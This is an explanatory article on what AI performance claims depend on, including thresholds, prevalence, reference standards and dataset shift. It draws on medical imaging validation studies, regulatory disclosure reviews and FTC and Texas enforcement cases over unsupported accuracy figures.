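# Performance claims for AI systems in new regions and on new hardware

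## What a performance claim states and which conditions it depends on

A performance claim for an AI system is a value of some accuracy measure and the conditions under which it was measured: the people or scenes, the equipment, the settings and the source of the true answers. A company might report that its software finds 90% of the cancers in a set of mammograms, or that a car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, rarely detects a vehicle that is not there. Hospitals, cities and vehicle fleets then use the system on different people, roads and machines. A difference between the data behind the claim and the data in use is called a distribution shift, and it can make the claimed figure useless, though some shifts don't affect it.

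In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that studies with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a diagnostic test performs in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the problem to this observation. Most of the vocabulary for this problem still comes from medical testing and applies to driving and robotics with little change.

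### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a tool that reads scans for one disease is claimed to have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. A hospital can do very little with these metrics alone.

The tool gives each scan a score and flags the scan if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so the 90% and 95% figures apply to one threshold, which a buyer must know to reproduce them. Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who choose the more extensive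 operation when this probability is 10% or above accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries arrived at thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

A performance claim also depends on which patients were included in the test. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system in the UK's National Health Service, first on stored images and then on live cases without affecting patients' care. The system does not handle women with breast implants, or examinations with missing or extra views. The live phase included 9,266 of 10,878 cases. The published figures therefore do not cover everyone who attends screening.

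In the same study, the system's measured sensitivity depended heavily on the reference standard, the method used to determine who had the disease. Sensitivity was 91.3% when the researchers counted only the cancers that screening found at the time, and 54.1% when they counted every cancer found within 39 months of the scan. The longer window added cancers found between screening rounds or at the next round three years later, and the system flagged only about a quarter of those. Readers therefore need to know the reference standard before they can compare sensitivity figures for different products.

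Equipment matters even within one manufacturer's range. On a newer Hologic mammography machine, Google's system would have recalled 10.9% of women for further tests, against 6.3% on an older Hologic model. (Different women sat in front of the two machines, so the hardware may not explain the whole gap.)

A performance claim also depends on when the system was tested, because software versions change. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) found that recall rates roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, not to the AI. A systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that several studies did not report which version of the AI they had tested. According to the review, a result for Transpara 1.7.0, one release of a commercial product, does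 not support a claim about Transpara in general.

In full, the invented claim would be that version 2.1 of the tool, when set to flag scores of 0.6 or more, flags 90% of true cases and leaves 95% of non-cases unflagged. These figures would apply to adults aged 50 to 70 who attended routine screening at three named hospitals in 2024 and were scanned on one model of scanner. Biopsy or two years of follow-up would determine which of them had the disease, and the claim would also give the share who did.

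### What a flag is worth

That last figure matters because doctors and patients see a flag and want to know how likely the disease is. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. People easily mistake sensitivity for it. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of the PSA test for prostate cancer. About 86% of patients with the cancer test positive, but the chance that a patient who tests positive has cancer also depends on how common the cancer is and how often healthy people test positive, so the 86% alone does not show that a positive result almost certainly means cancer.

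With p for prevalence, the share of people who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If 2% of the people scanned have the disease, then 200 out of 10,000 have it, and the hypothetical tool flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which adds 490 false alarms. In total it flags 670 people, or 6.7%, and about 27% of the flags are correct. In a region where prevalence is 0.5%, only 50 people in 10,000 have the disease. The tool flags 45 of them and about 498 of the other 9,950, so only about 8% of the flags are correct, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before. A manager who tracked only the share of people flagged would see it fall from 6.7% to 5.4%, and might well not suspect that the flags had become less reliable.

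Even this arithmetic may be too optimistic, since it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 primer, advises readers to treat the two as stable "for all intents and purposes" and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic. Usher-Smith and colleagues think such exceptions are normal. Most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and tests are most often wrong about people near the dividing line. A hospital clinic sees more advanced disease than a screening programme does, so the same test tends to look more sensitive in the clinic.

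Their hypothetical example is a test for bacterial infection. One study compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports 97% for both sensitivity and specificity. At 10% prevalence, 78% of positive results would then be right. Another study, in the general population, reports 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, so 50% of positive results would be right at the same prevalence. The effect is less regular in real data. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. The formula still gives a useful first estimate for a new region, but it corrects only part of the difference.

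### Ranking and calibration

AUC and calibration describe a model's scores before anyone sets a threshold. AUC is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model assigns patients a 10% risk of disease, about 10% of them have it.

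A model can rank patients well by risk and still be badly calibrated. An external validation tests a finished model on data from places or times not used in its development. In one such validation with 894 women, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. When it predicted a 10% risk, the actual risk therefore tended to be higher, and surgeons who relied on a 10% threshold there would have accepted more risk than they intended.

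### Kinds of shift

Here x is the input, such as a scan, and y is the true answer. The data at any site follow some joint distribution p(x, y), and a shift occurs when that distribution differs from the distribution of the data the claim is based on. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers had used the same term for different kinds of shift and different terms for the same kind, so the symbols are less ambiguous than the terms.

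Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the mix of inputs, while p(y|x) stays the same, so a given input still implies the same answer. Prevalence shift, or label shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, sick people's scans look the same as before, but sick people make up a larger or smaller share of those scanned. The invented tool's move from 2% to 0.5% prevalence is a shift of this kind only. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), where the same input now has a different true answer.

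*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a variable z for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image x records imperfectly. Acquisition shift is then a change in p(x|z), so the same anatomy produces a different image. Most of the examples below come from that article and a review, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026).

| Shift | Regional example | Hardware example |
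|---|---|---|
| Covariate, p(x) | Patients of a different age, whose brains differ in size and appearance | A new scanner also changes the mix of images; acquisition shift is the narrower name |
| Prevalence, p(y) | Disease incidence differs between regions | None: a scanner does not change who is ill |
| Concept, p(y given x) | Health centres grade the same lesion by different rules | The same score stands for a different risk on another machine |
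| Acquisition, p(x given z) | Hospitals in different regions follow different imaging protocols | Development on a 3-tesla research MRI scanner, use on 1.5-tesla clinical ones |

The hardware entry for concept shift, from a Swiss screening programme, treats the AI's score as the input. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product that gives each mammogram a score of up to 100. Cancers found by screening had a median score of 28 on Philips machines and 75 on Siemens machines.

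Moving a system usually involves several rows of the table at once. In Castro and colleagues' example, a research team develops a model on mostly older patients with the stronger scanner and then releases it into ordinary clinics, so age and image quality change together. The effects of region and scanner are also hard to separate. Of the five British screening services in the Google study, one used only Siemens machines and two used only Hologic. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, could compare them better because a single UK region used three makes of scanner. Their system's specificity was between 89.2% and 89.9% in that region, but ranged from 89.2% to 96.1% across all sites and scanners. Region mattered more than scanner for that product, but Blum and colleagues found large differences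 between machines within a single Swiss canton, so neither can be assumed in advance to matter more.

Misidentifying the shift can do harm because the remedies differ. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that correcting for prevalence when the real cause is a covariate shift may drastically worsen calibration and clinical results. Remedies for acquisition shift also fail on a prevalence shift. Where centres grade by different rules, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than recalibrating the labels or having experts relabel some of the data.

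### Why AUC can hold while a fixed threshold fails

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, however high her risk.

Google's system had a milder problem in London. Kelly and colleagues set its threshold using images from around 2016 and went live in late 2023. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new data, but at that threshold the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers had to change the threshold within weeks.

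*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) analyzes a lidar system that detects cars. The system discards any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, to limit the average share of wrong detections among those it keeps. Four changes at a new site can stop such a threshold from maintaining that limit. Right and wrong detections may become harder to separate, wrong detections may become more common, all the uncertainty values may shift up or down, or wrong detections may cluster differently across the recorded frames. Only the first of these changes affects AUC.

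The threshold was chosen in clear weather to keep the share of accepted detections that were wrong below 10%. In rain, that share rose from 9% to 17%, although the AUC was if anything slightly better (0.856, up from 0.844) and the threshold accepted almost the same fraction of right detections, and of wrong ones, as before. The share rose because 42% of all detections in rain were wrong before the threshold was applied, compared with 33% in clear weather, and because the wrong ones were spread differently over the frames.

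An uncertainty threshold carried over from one public dataset to another failed for another reason. The datasets had different sensors and locations, and their detectors were trained separately. AUC rose from 0.749 to 0.905, but the uncertainty values were lower, so the old threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%.

These results assume that frames are independent evidence, but neighbouring frames are not. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too few recordings to determine whether any transferred threshold broke its limit. The rainy drives also differed from the dry ones in location and traffic. The size of the effect might depend on these differences, but the mechanisms do not.

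### Who makes, checks and relies on claims

The provider puts the system on the market and makes the performance claim, and is sometimes legally required to declare the system's accuracy. An assessor checks the evidence before sale. The assessor may be a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices in the United States, or an independent body with a government mandate, as for many medical devices in the EU. The deployer is the organization that uses the system and relies on the claim, such as a hospital, city or fleet operator.

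The parties to a performance claim each know something that the others may not. The product in the Swiss mammography programme carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, and its licence covered all the mammography machines in use. According to an executive of the company, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no detailed account. The programme also used Philips machines, and its staff did not know at first that the product gave much lower scores on images from those machines. With a single threshold for all machines, the product would have flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and 65.7% on Philips images, though the Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers.

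A deployer in that position does best to start with the evidence that is easiest to get: what the provider tested, on whom and with which machines, and then how similar systems performed after similar moves. The deployer can next use the site's own data to estimate performance roughly or, if the true answers are available, to test the system properly and set a local threshold. The new use may also need separate approval, with its own evidence requirements. Once the system is running, someone has to keep measuring its performance, because the site's patients, machines and software will keep changing.

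## Checking what a published claim was tested on

Anyone can look up part of the evidence behind a medical AI product, but where to look depends on the country. The FDA publishes evidence summaries, often written by the manufacturer, for most of the AI devices it authorizes. Japanese law requires a package insert with product information for clinicians. In the EU, manufacturers need clinical evidence to obtain the CE mark, but *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) notes that this evidence is not public, so buyers often have to rely on journal articles alone. The table lists seven things to look for in any of these documents.

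| Look for | What a missing answer may hide |
|---|---|
| Number of sites and countries | One hospital's patients and habits produced the result |
| Makes and models of equipment | The tool does badly on a machine the buyer owns, or nobody has tried it there |
| Software version and threshold | The provider now sells another version, or quotes a setting that nobody would use |
| Retrospective or prospective design | Nobody has run the tool in a working clinic |
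| Excluded cases | Difficult or unreadable cases dropped out of the calculation |
| How the labels were made | The "true" answers contain errors, or the tool itself influenced them |
| Whether development and test data share a source | The model learned the quirks of that source, or had already met the same patients |

Someone may have run the test even if the entry is blank. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, acknowledge that white papers and journal articles sometimes contain details missing from the inserts. But until the provider supplies the missing information, a deployer cannot rule out the problem in the right-hand column.

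### Sites and countries

In 2021, Wu and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them, they found no public report of a test at more than one site, according to Pharma News Intelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities*. They also found that chest X-ray models performed much worse when moved between hospitals.

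Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, extended the count to 1,227 summaries, up to July 2025, and used the language model GPT-4.1 to read them. The share of summaries that mention a multi-site test rose from 20% to over 50%. The true share may be a little lower, because when people checked 78 devices, they agreed with 97% of the model's "not multi-site" labels but only 85% of its "multi-site" ones.

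A claim can also mention several sites without listing them. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) manually reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 81.6% did not give the number of sites. Among the rest, the median was four.

Few papers test a product on data from more than one country. Antonissen and colleagues examined 173 CE-marked radiology products on the market in March 2023, and a third had no peer-reviewed paper. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review, 41% used data from several centres and 10% used data from several countries.

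Kikuchi and colleagues read the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan had approved by the end of 2024. Only five inserts contain any information about the test sites. One of them is for a Siemens tool that detects lung nodules on chest CT, which was tested on 232 cases from five US institutions and two public databases. A Japanese hospital reading that insert can at least see that none of the institutions was Japanese.

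### Equipment

The insert for the Siemens tool also shows why results should be split by make of scanner. Overall, the tool found 67.7% of nodules and raised about 1.8 false alarms per patient. On Siemens and Canon scanners, it found 69% of nodules on each make, but it raised 2.9 false alarms per patient on Siemens and 1.3 on Canon. A hospital with only one of these makes would have misjudged its radiologists' workload if it had relied on the overall figure.

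Such detail is unusual. Four of the 20 Japanese inserts list the makes of equipment used when the software was tested on its own, and three give results for each make. About a third of the newer papers on CE-marked products used data from more than one manufacturer.

### Version and threshold

One Japanese product gives each chest X-ray a confidence score for pneumonia. If doctors act on scores of 30% or more, the product's sensitivity is 98.1% and its specificity is 36.6%. At 65% or more, sensitivity is 53.8% and specificity is 91.6%. An advertisement that quoted 98.1% sensitivity and 91.6% specificity would be using two real figures, but no single threshold gives both.

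In the United States, readers often have no sensitivity or specificity figure whose threshold they could check. Lin and colleagues found a sensitivity figure in only 24% of the summaries and a specificity figure in 22%.

Manufacturers had revised 12 of the 20 Japanese inserts at least once, so a buyer should note the edition and date of the insert a figure comes from, then ask which software release the figure describes.

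### Retrospective or prospective

In a retrospective test, researchers run the tool on cases a hospital has already stored. In a prospective test, they plan the study first and then collect cases as patients arrive. Wu and colleagues found only retrospective tests for 126 of the 130 devices they reviewed, and no prospective test for any of the 54 high-risk ones.

Li and colleagues found that the share of summaries describing a prospective test stayed near 10% throughout, even as multi-site tests became more common. Lin and colleagues found prospective data for only 53 of 691 devices, though 56% of the summaries did not make clear when the data had been collected.

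Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for 34 (2.5%) of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Four of the 34 trials were retrospective, and 23 took place only in the United States. The 2.5% is a minimum because the researchers located trials through links in the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial that a manufacturer ran but did not link there.

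*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered 903 devices up to August 2024. According to Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about half of the devices' summaries reported a clinical performance study, and a quarter stated that none had been done. Coleman also cites research in which devices without reported validation had more recalls per device.

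### Cases the tool never analyzed

A sensitivity figure may leave out every case that the tool failed to process. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at a large Dublin hospital. The hospital used a commercial tool from Aidoc to look for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, on CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. The tool did not analyze 1,179 of the 5,523 such scans between September and December 2023.

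Radiologists' reports identified an embolism on 35 scans. The tool had analyzed 32 of these and flagged 21, a sensitivity of 65.6%. The other three were among the scans it never analyzed. Those patients got no alert, so for the hospital's purposes the tool missed them too, and its sensitivity was 21 out of 35, or 60%. In general:

sensitivity on all cases = sensitivity on analyzed cases × share of true cases analyzed

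Overall sensitivity here is 0.656 × 32/35 = 0.60. The second factor is the share of scans with embolisms that the tool analyzed, which is easy to confuse with the share of all scans it analyzed (78.7%). If embolisms had been as common on the skipped scans as on the others, the tool would have skipped about nine of them instead of three, and overall sensitivity would have been about 52%. A buyer therefore needs to know which kinds of scan a tool skips as well as how many.

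Half of the skipped scans showed either the arteries of the heart or the aortic arch and neck. The tool analyzed little more than a third of all scans of these two types because the hospital's set-up did not at first send them to the right model. Staff corrected this near the end of the period, after contacting the vendor. The researchers could not work out why the tool had missed the other skipped scans. A retrospective test on a hand-picked set of scans would probably not have exposed the set-up fault.

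Some exclusions are deliberate. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, almost all excluded children, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. Even when a study includes a group, it may not report how the tool performed on that group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 validation studies of radiology products, and only 77 gave both patient numbers and results for at least one age, sex or ethnic group.

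### Labels

The 60% in Dublin may still be too high, because the labels came from the radiologists' signed reports and nobody reread all the images. A radiology trainee received the tool's alerts, so a clot it flagged was more likely to reach the report than one it missed. A clot that both the tool and the radiologists overlooked was not counted as a miss. O'Herlihy and colleagues cite another study in which 72% of the incidental embolisms found by a later AI-assisted review had originally gone unreported. The Dublin sample also had only 35 cases, so a 95% confidence interval around 60% runs from about 44% to 74%.

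Labels can also measure the wrong thing. Five of the Japanese products check chest CT scans for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia, and their inserts count patients with a positive PCR test as the true cases. PCR detects the virus, and some infected people have clear lungs, so a tool could be marked wrong for correctly finding no pneumonia.

The metric needs as much scrutiny as the label. The Dublin tool's accuracy, the share of its answers that were right, was 99.6% on the scans it analyzed. But only 0.7% of those scans showed an embolism, so a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 99.3%.

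### Shared sources

If the test data come from the same hospital or collection as the development data, a good result may not hold elsewhere. Public databases need particular care because many developers train on them. Images of the same person can also end up in both the development and test data, in which case the test partly measures memorization.

Testing by someone other than the vendor helps, because an outside team is more likely to bring its own data. Of the newer papers on CE-marked products, 45% were independent of the vendor, a slightly smaller share than in the earlier review.

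### Enforcement against unsupported claims

US authorities have acted against several companies over accuracy figures. Workado sold software for detecting AI-generated text and advertised over 98% accuracy on all types of such text. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that the company lacked reliable evidence for this claim. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the developers had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing copy. The product was therefore subject to a distribution shift from the start, which customers could not see from the advertised figure. Its accuracy on non-academic text was about 53%.

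The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and send the FTC compliance reports. The proposed terms also required Workado to post a description of the evidence for a claim on the product's web page within a day of making the claim, which would help any buyer. The FTC later made the order final.

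IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for uses such as home security. It advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, "zero gender or racial bias" and training on millions of faces. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, alleges that the company had no tests to support the first two claims. It had, however, submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory that publishes its test results, so any customer could have checked them. Error rates in those tests differed by sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 none of the company's algorithms ranked in the top 100 at recognizing that two images show the same person. The software was trained on pictures of about 100,000 people, not millions, plus variants of those pictures that the company had generated.

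The FTC's final order, from January 2025, forbids IntelliVision to misrepresent the accuracy of its facial recognition software or the software's performance across demographic groups. IntelliVision must now support claims about either with competent and reliable testing. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

The third case concerned Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals generative AI software that drafts summaries of patients' records. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's 2024 article *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two figures are equal, and without definitions a hospital could not tell what either one counted.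 One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean 54 errors in the 5.4 million summaries Pieces had produced. If the rate were per statement and each summary held 20 statements, there would be over 1,000. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

The Texas Attorney General concluded that Pieces's metrics were "likely inaccurate". Pieces agreed that for five years it would define any such metric in its advertising and explain the calculation. It may instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces paid no money. Healthcare Dive reported that the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

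All three companies settled, so no court decided how much evidence an accuracy figure needs. The FTC's more recent activity has addressed other issues. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an "Active Listening" marketing service, but that dispute was about a falsely claimed capability, not an error rate. In July the agency proposed a policy statement on developers who alter their models' outputs in response to state laws. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this proposal with the FTC's earlier focus on deceptive claims about what AI can do.

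### Why providers disclose little

Most of the available explanations come from outsiders. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives. Start-ups have to raise money quickly, and investors reward FDA clearance more than proof that patients benefit. Insurers may pay for a cleared device regardless of the evidence for it. The usual US route to market, 510(k), requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to run a prospective trial. These pressures and rules explain why providers do so little testing better than they explain why providers say so little about the tests they do run.

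A simpler reason for the missing validation details may be that the rules often let vendors omit them. The EU's planned public register of devices, Eudamed, was still unfilled when *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* appeared, and it is not designed to include those details. Disclosure also depends on custom. In *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, which covered veterinary AI, 36.8% of imaging vendors reported specific accuracy metrics, compared with 2.1% of vendors of generative and note-taking tools.

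Coleman, who works at a US think tank, argues against compulsory outside review of training data because expert reviews are expensive, and rural hospitals might be unable to afford what large ones can. Coleman prefers voluntary software that warns a doctor when a patient's image looks unlike the data used to develop and test the device. The software could catch an unusual scan, but it would not show a hospital how many cases the provider had left out of its sensitivity figure.

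Asking the provider sometimes works. The lung screening study relied on vendors' answers about their products and used public material for vendors that did not reply. A hospital has more leverage than a researcher because it can make the seven answers a condition of purchase. The contract can borrow wording from the Texas agreement, which calls for either a definition of each metric and the method behind it or an independent audit.

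## How medical AI has performed at other hospitals and on other scanners

Most medical AI loses some accuracy at hospitals that had no part in its development, but the size of the loss varies widely. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external results of 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. Seventy did worse on external data, 42 of them by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 by at least 0.10.

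Yu and colleagues found no significant link between external performance and the size of the development dataset or the number of institutions that supplied it, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. A long list of training hospitals is therefore weak reassurance for a buyer. Good external results can also mislead. The algorithm that improved most on external data was tested on a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

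The 86 algorithms covered different diseases, body parts and metrics, so the reviewers could not calculate an average drop in performance. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, an earlier meta-analysis, pooled results for two cancers. Sensitivity was 89% in studies that tested a model on data from its own source and 83% in studies that used external data. Specificity was 83% and 85%, respectively. However, the two groups of studies tested different models, and few of these were products a hospital could buy.

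### Brain bleeds: many studies of commercial tools

Software for detecting bleeding on head CT scans is among the most studied commercial medical AI. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 studies of commercial systems with 29 of research algorithms. The commercial systems' sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points lower in routine use than in controlled validation studies, and their specificity was 3.2 points lower. The relative fall in sensitivity was 8.1%, which implies a drop from about 95% to about 87%. The systems would then miss about 13 of every 100 bleeds instead of about 5.

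These figures compare two groups of studies, and the products and patients in the groups may have differed. The article also contradicts itself about research algorithms, reporting that their specificity both fell and rose. The 0.077 is a rough guide to the size of the problem, and a hospital can't expect to get an accurate figure by subtracting it from a vendor's.

Results for a single vendor's tool are more informative. The same meta-analysis lists three studies of Aidoc's software for detecting brain bleeds. Its sensitivity was 89% in an American study, 87% in a Swiss one and 68% in an Austrian one, with specificity between 94% and 97% in all three. A hospital relying only on the American study would expect the tool to miss 11 of every 100 bleeds, but it might miss 32.

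*Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports pooled sensitivity of 94.4% on private datasets and 94.5% on public ones. Developers often train on public data, so the similar figures are weak evidence of how a particular product will perform once a hospital installs it.

### One default threshold in four hospitals

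In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026), Basar, Seker and colleagues tested hChestXR at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. They used the manufacturer's threshold at every hospital and changed nothing for local conditions. All 940 patients had had a chest X-ray and a CT scan, and the researchers used the CT to confirm which findings were present. They counted a finding as a true case only if radiologists judged that it was also visible on the X-ray.

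For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), overall sensitivity was 84% and specificity was 87%. By hospital, sensitivity ranged from 69% to 91% and specificity from 81% to 95%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 86% and specificity from 73% to 92%.

The published ranges and patient counts imply that the lowest figure in each of the four ranges came from the same hospital, in Istanbul. Only 13 of its 299 patients (4%) had an effusion, compared with about 26% to 33% at the other three hospitals. The tool detected nine of the 13, and the 95% confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from about 42% to 87%, so chance could explain the low result. The low specificity was measured in 286 patients and is much less likely to be due to chance.

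Only 14% of the effusion flags in Istanbul were correct, compared with 89% at the best hospital. Low prevalence in Istanbul accounts for part of this gap. Even if specificity there had been 95%, the best figure in the study, only about 39% of the flags would have been correct at the same sensitivity.

Having fewer sick patients would, if anything, normally raise a hospital's specificity, so the difference probably had another cause. The Istanbul hospital took its X-rays on a Siemens model that none of the others used. Each hospital's own team decided which findings were visible, so the labels may also have differed. The company that makes the product is based in Istanbul, so distance from the developer does not explain the result. The researchers warn that their study design cannot identify the cause. They had only the tool's yes-or-no answers, not the underlying scores, so they could not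 check whether a different threshold would have helped.

Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, ran a commercial product on 1,419 head CT scans from patients with suspected stroke at a Bulgarian hospital. For strokes caused by a blocked artery, the AUC was 0.93, but at the default threshold the software found only 59.2% of cases. The researchers had the software's scores, so they could test other thresholds. A much lower one would have found 86.1% of cases with almost no loss of specificity. They chose that threshold using the same scans, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

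Some of those misses were unavoidable, because a blocked artery may leave no visible trace on CT in the first hours and the reference standard included diagnoses that doctors made later. On the same scanner and patients, BrainScan found 96.7% of bleeds at its default setting. A product can therefore be ready for one of its advertised tasks at a new hospital but need adjustment for another.

### Where performance held

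In August 2026, researchers reported testing RBfracture, a product that detects broken bones in the limbs, on 500 consecutive patients from each of three hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. According to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals*, sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86% and specificity from 93% to 96%, and the researchers found no significant difference between the hospitals on either.

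The one exception was sensitivity on X-rays of wrists, hands and fingers, which was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two. This weakness was not visible in the first hospital's overall figure because sensitivity was higher on other body parts. An emergency department that planned to use the tool mainly for hand injuries would need to know the 75% figure, but a summary of the study's main results would not include it.

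The largest study in which performance held is *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, which covered 275,900 mammograms from seven screening sites in the UK and Hungary. Two people normally read each mammogram there, and a third opinion settles disagreements. The researchers simulated replacing the second reader with an AI system called Mia. They fixed its version beforehand and set its thresholds on other women's images. With every make of machine, double reading with Mia was at least non-inferior to two human readers on all five main measures, meaning the results ruled out a relative loss of more than 10%.

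Human readers did much to keep those results stable. On its own, Mia wrongly flagged about 10% of healthy women at the British sites, while the first human readers wrongly flagged between 3% and 5%. The extra flags went to arbitration, where people rejected most of them. The share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but the share of women recalled for more tests in the UK stayed at 3.8%. A clinic that acted directly on Mia's flags would have recalled many more healthy women.

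Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer*, compared two makes of mammography machine within one European screening centre. The AUC of Transpara 1.6.0 was 0.93 on Siemens images and 0.92 on Hologic images, and the researchers concluded that its accuracy did not depend on the make. But at a threshold of 10, the top score, it found 90.1% of cancers on Siemens images and 81.8% on Hologic images, with specificity of 86.4% and 89.7% respectively. The difference in sensitivity could be chance, because only 33 women with cancer had been on the Hologic machines, but the specificity figures come from thousands of women and differ by too much for chance to explain. The make of machine seems to have shifted the scores slightly without affecting how well the software ranked the women.

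The table shows how much each product's results varied between hospitals, studies or machines at one threshold. The Aidoc studies may have used different versions or settings.

| Product and task | Compared across | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBfracture, broken limbs | Three hospitals | 80–86% | 93–96% |
| Transpara, breast cancer | Two makes of machine | 82–90% | 86–90% |
| Mia alone, breast cancer | Four centres, each with its own make | 77–86% | 89–96% |
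| Aidoc, brain bleeds | Three studies | 68–89% | 94–97% |
| hChestXR, pleural effusion | Four hospitals | 69–91% | 81–95% |
| hChestXR, consolidation | Four hospitals | 43–86% | 73–92% |

The first three products shared the advantage of doing one well-defined job each. Breast screening programmes invite women of similar ages and take their mammograms in a standard way, and a broken wrist is much the same in Copenhagen and Rotterdam. Transpara's developers had also trained it on images from both makes of machine in the comparison. Consolidation has vaguer edges, and radiologists disagree more about whether it is visible.

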